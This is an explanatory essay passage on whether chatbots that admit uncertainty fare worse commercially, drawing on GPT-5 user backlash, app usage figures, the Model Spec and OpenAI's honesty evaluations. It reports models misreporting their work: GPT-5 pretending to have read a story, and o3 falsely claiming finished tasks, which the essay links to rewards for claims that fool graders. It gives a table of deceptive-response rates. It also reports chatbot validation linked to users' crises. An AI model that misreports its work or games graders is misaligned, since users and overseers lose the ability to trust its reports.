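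At least one user has complained about a model showing too little doubt. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a writer who had used GPT-4o to critique fiction. The writer reported that GPT-5 hallucinated twice in one session and then pretended to have read a story that it clearly hadn't. A more honest model might have kept this customer happier.

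Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* offers a simpler explanation, that users of any hugely popular product hate change. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. When it prepared to retire the model for good in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still used it daily. The share would be higher among paying users, the only ones who could choose it. Even so, the figure suggests that the volume of the campaign to keep GPT-4o was a poor guide to how many customers cared enough to stay with it.

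In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo with goals that included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began to let customers choose a friendlier personality. This is the best evidence here for Xing's general view that commercial pressure can work against a more responsible chatbot. But "safer" in this case meant less validating and better at handling mental health crises, so the evidence supports his claim about admitting ignorance only by analogy.

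### What usage figures can't separate

People did spend less time with ChatGPT that autumn. Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* reports that daily use of the app in the United States fell from 28 minutes on 30 July to 20.5 in late October. Among Gen Z users it fell from 31 minutes to 18. Apptopia's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* reports that the number of daily users worldwide stopped growing in early September.

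The peak came eight days before GPT-5's release, so it is hard to blame that model for the decline. Rivals had also launched popular new image and video features, which Apptopia considers a possible cause, and ChatGPT's daily users had stopped growing before, for a month around the start of 2025, before growth resumed. Time in the app also isn't a clear measure of satisfaction, because a chatbot that gives the right answer the first time, or says at once that it doesn't know, can shorten a visit without disappointing the user.

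Comparing companies is no easier. Fortune (2026) reported, using Apptopia's data, that Claude's users spent an average of 34.7 minutes a day with it in January 2026, more than users of any other AI app. Claude models had also done well in Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge and hallucination a few months earlier. Someone could combine these two facts to argue that caution attracts customers.

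The correlation would prove very little. Claude had fewer users than its main rivals, and those users may have had long, difficult tasks that would lead them to spend more time with any chatbot. The products also differ in price, speed, coding ability and the other software they work with. A more capable model can both make fewer errors and attract more customers, even if nobody cares how it expresses doubt. There are too few large chatbots, with too many differences between them, for a statistical adjustment to reliably isolate the effect of confidence.

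A company could isolate the effect of admitting doubt by randomly dividing its customers into two groups. Both would get the same model at the same price, but one group's version would abstain or hedge in some cases where the other would answer outright. The company would count how many customers in each group renewed their subscriptions. The experiment would have to run for months to give users time to discover confident errors. OpenAI already compares versions by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it has most of what it would need. Its account of the April update describes those tests but gives no result for abstention.

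A company that tracked only renewals would also miss customers who take some of their questions elsewhere. According to Fortune, one in five AI users now uses more than one app. Someone who gets "I don't know" from ChatGPT can ask Gemini the same question and keep using both. At least at first, the company would keep the customer and lose only the query, which it would notice only if it also measured what people stopped asking.

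Some of this feedback affects the product without a deliberate experiment. ChatGPT's router, the software that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a query, learns from measured correctness, users' preferences and how often users switch models. If people tend to switch away from a model that admits doubt, the router could learn to send them to a more confident one, unless its training gives correctness enough weight to prevent this.

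### Honesty as a selling point

OpenAI doesn't seem to think that honesty is bad for sales in general. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that its demonstrations of GPT-5 emphasised lower hallucination rates alongside better performance on software engineering tests. The system card backs this up with results from real ChatGPT conversations. The default model's responses were 44% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a major factual error, and the thinking model's were 78% less likely than o3's. (A language model did the grading. It agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time, and OpenAI thinks that the model was more often right when they disagreed.)

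But "fewer errors" is a more attractive promise than "more admissions of ignorance". A buyer who hears that a model makes 44% fewer serious errors will probably imagine getting the right answer instead. OpenAI presents the SimpleQA results in the system card the same way. It lists accuracy and hallucination rate and praises the small model's improved "abstention behavior", but readers have to work out that the model didn't answer about half the questions.

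*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" toward which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems, so the Spec doesn't describe how the models already behave. GPT-5's default model answered 47% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and the Spec ranks a wrong answer below no answer, whether or not the model hedges. A developer can sincerely prefer abstention to error and still sell a model that usually guesses, because the developer also has to consider accuracy, speed and whether people enjoy the product.

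### Who pays for a confident error?

When a free chatbot makes up what PGGB stands for, the harm falls on the user, who usually wastes a few minutes. The developer loses something only if the user finds out and cares enough to go elsewhere, so Xing's prediction is most plausible for casual consumer chat.

Even serious harm to users doesn't necessarily reduce demand. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Those suits could cost the company money, but ChatGPT still had about 800 million weekly users, up from 700 million when GPT-5 came out. These harms came from validation and dangerous advice as well as from false statements, so the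 cases don't isolate the effect of hallucinations.

In medicine and law, a professional is usually responsible for checking a model's output before it can harm a patient or client. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites research showing that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, fabricated misleading text in transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor who relies on such a transcript could harm a patient and be held responsible, whereas checking a passage marked as doubtful would only take time. A lawyer who relies on an invented citation faces a similar risk. These buyers have a much better reason than casual users to pay for a model that expresses doubt, provided that it marks the right passages, because if it marks everything they have to redo the work themselves.

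The Model Spec treats medical, legal and financial questions differently from ordinary ones, telling models to inform users without giving the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. If a user asks about dizziness on standing up, for instance, a model may explain the typical cause and when to see a doctor, but it shouldn't simply state a diagnosis. This protects users and probably OpenAI too. But a model would add the same advice to see a doctor whether it was 60% or 99% sure of the cause, so following this rule isn't quite the same as expressing uncertainty.

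Businesses that use a chatbot to serve their own customers have another reason to value restraint. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes another case, in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. An airline in that position has to handle the complaint and may have to compensate the customer or honour what the chatbot promised. The company that built the model loses revenue only if the airline switches to another supplier or negotiates a lower price. The airline's expense from one mistake is therefore weak evidence that confident models do worse in the market, unless the mistake also changes what the airline buys next.

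### When the model acts

An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks, such as editing software or making purchases, instead of only answering questions. If it falsely reports that it has finished a task, its owner may build on work that doesn't exist. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI suggests that models can learn to do this because a false claim that gets past an imperfect grader earns a high reward.

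For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the thinking model tasks that it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed network or hardware access that it didn't have, some browsing tasks came with broken tools, and some requests left out something essential, such as the image that a question was about. The company then compared the two models:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
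| Deceptive responses on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses to questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable or flawed questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests resemble OpenAI's training, which rewarded the model for honesty about impossible tasks, and the model improved a lot on them. The benefit carried over only partly to the last test, AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions that lack a proper answer. The model still failed to abstain almost half the time on that test.

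OpenAI did this work even though it might make the model look less capable in a demonstration. That is some evidence that it expected customers for agents to value an honest report of failure, though it may also have had safety reasons. These customers are more likely than casual users to notice a false claim of success, because they will find that code is missing when they try to run it.

Customers can still lose patience with an agent that stops too often. The Model Spec tells models to seek confirmation before actions that go beyond what a request clearly implies, and gives the example of a text meant for a user's spouse that goes to an ex. It also warns that trivial questions waste the user's time. Where possible, the model should ask and continue with preliminary work while it waits.
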